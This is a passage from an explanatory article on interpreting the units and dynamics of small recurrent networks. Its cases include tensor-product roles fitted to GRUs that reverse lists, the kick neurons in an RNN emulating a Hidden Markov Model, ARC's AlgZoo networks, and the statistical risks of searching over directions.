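where $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and $W$ and $b$ turn the result into a state of the right size.

Suppose the letters A, B and C have the fillers 1, 2 and 3, and the first and second positions have the roles (1, 1) and (1, −1). The pair CA becomes $3(1,1) + 1(1,-1) = (4, 2)$, BB becomes (4, 0) and AC becomes (4, −2). The first unit is 4 for all three pairs, so it identifies neither letter. Half the sum of the two units gives the first letter, and half their difference gives the second. The roles (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce a representation with the same structure, but each unit would hold one letter.

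To test real networks, McCoy and colleagues trained ten pairs of GRUs to reverse lists of up to six letters. In each pair, one GRU read the list into a single state, and the other wrote the reversed list from that state. The researchers fitted the equation to these states, then gave the second GRU the equation's output in place of the real state. When the role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, the second GRU still reversed at least 99.98 per cent of the lists in every pair.

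This equation evidently fits for a better reason than having enough parameters. An alternative with 729 roles, one for each combination of neighbouring letters, did worse than the successful scheme, which had 21. Giving every letter the same role, which discards the order, failed for reversal but worked for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

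The substitution shows that the equation captures everything the second GRU needs. It doesn't show that the real state contains everything in the equation, because roles that count from both ends could also imitate a network that counts from only one end. The method also can't detect whether single units are interpretable. $W$ can undo any rotation of the state, so a network with a separate unit for each letter and position would also pass. The onion code fits the same equation, although its letters can't be recovered linearly when each position's role is a single number.

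McCoy and colleagues also made targeted edits in large language models, which are transformers. They changed the role of "clever" in a model's internal representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

### An orbit and six neurons

Analysing the activity of all units together can also lead back to single units. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained simple recurrent networks to imitate a process that switches at random between hidden states. In the simplest case, the process has two states and a 5 per cent chance of switching at each step. One state almost always produces the first of three symbols, and the other almost always produces the third. The network has 150 units, which set negative values to zero, and its only input is random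 noise.

The researchers found only one fixed point, rather than one for each hidden state. Without noise, the network settled there and stopped switching. With noise, its state moved around a closed loop that analysing the fixed point alone would have missed. The state lingered in one slow region while the network mostly produced one symbol, passed through a short "kick-zone", and then moved quickly to the other slow region.

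Two groups of three "kick neurons" start the jumps, one group for each direction. Before the units set negative values to zero, the values of these neurons are strongly negative in the slow regions, near zero in the kick-zone and positive during a jump. Near zero, a little noise determines whether they turn on. The neurons in each group excite one another and inhibit the other group. Two larger populations, with about 70 neurons, accumulate the noise that drives the kick neurons.

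A search for units that track the hidden state could easily have missed the kick neurons, because these neurons are silent for most of the time the network spends in either state. The researchers knew where to look from the map of the loop.

The researchers then intervened, using the same starting states and noise for each comparison. Silencing the kick neurons kept the network in its current region, and so did removing the noise they receive from the larger populations. Doubling their activity made the network overshoot the other region. Similar changes to neurons outside those populations did not disrupt the switching. This is good evidence for the neurons' role, because the researchers predicted where on the loop the interventions should matter and what should happen there. The detailed account of the circuit comes from the network with two hidden states, but networks for more complicated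 processes appear to reuse the same mechanism.

### A network with 432 weights

Even exact formulas for units may not explain a network. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks. It includes recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These recurrent networks have no gates, and each unit sets negative values to zero.

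| Units | Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | incomplete |

In the largest of these, the researchers found formulas for five of the 16 neurons. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 follow these rules almost exactly:

$$n_2' = \max(0,\, n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4' = \max(0,\, x - n_2 - n_4)$$

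where $x$ is the new number and a prime marks the new value. On the list 3, 5, 4 they give:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, and their sum is the largest number so far. Again, no single neuron holds the most useful quantity, although here each neuron also has a clear meaning. Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neurons 1 and 6, for example, compare the latest number with the largest number in a list that leaves out one earlier entry. If the omitted entry is the largest, the largest number left is the second-largest in the full list. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand, which was 99 per cent accurate.

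These labels are far more precise than "quotation cell" and cover nearly a third of the network. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the hand-built network. The formulas are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how their errors combine.

ARC requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights. The two-unit network meets this standard. Its output depends on comparing two numbers, each multiplied by a coefficient, and the two coefficients agree to about one part in 2,048 in the regions where mistakes can happen. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Nobody can yet estimate the 95.3 per cent figure this way as accurately as random testing can with the same amount of computing.

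This standard is very demanding, and a formula for neuron 2 is still useful for understanding what the neuron does. But correct labels aren't enough to predict how often the network will fail, or on which lists.

### What the wider search costs

Searching combinations of units makes it easier to find a correlation that exists only by chance. With 1,000 independent observations, a regression on 512 units unrelated to a property will typically reach a correlation of about 0.72 with it, compared with about 0.10 for the best single unit. The correlation disappears on new text, so testing on separate text is even more important for a direction than for a unit. A direction should also be compared with random directions, just as the lists of strongest inputs should be.

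As with single units, a direction may pass these tests even if the network doesn't use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites trained networks that encoded linguistic properties their tasks didn't require.

Pictures of trajectories are easy to cherry-pick too, because the researcher chooses which two directions to plot and which examples to draw. A smooth path can also arise by chance. A long random walk in a space with very many dimensions has about three-quarters of its variance along its first two principal components, so it looks simple in a two-dimensional plot even though it has no preferred direction. Comparisons with untrained networks, such as the one for the sentiment classifiers, help with this problem, and interventions like those on the kick neurons help more.

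*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends treating the choice between units, directions and trajectories as a hypothesis and checking the neighbouring levels. Someone who finds a selective unit should test whether the other units still carry the property without it. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode what an animal's task required after excluding every individually selective neuron. Someone who finds a direction should test whether a few units are enough to carry the property.
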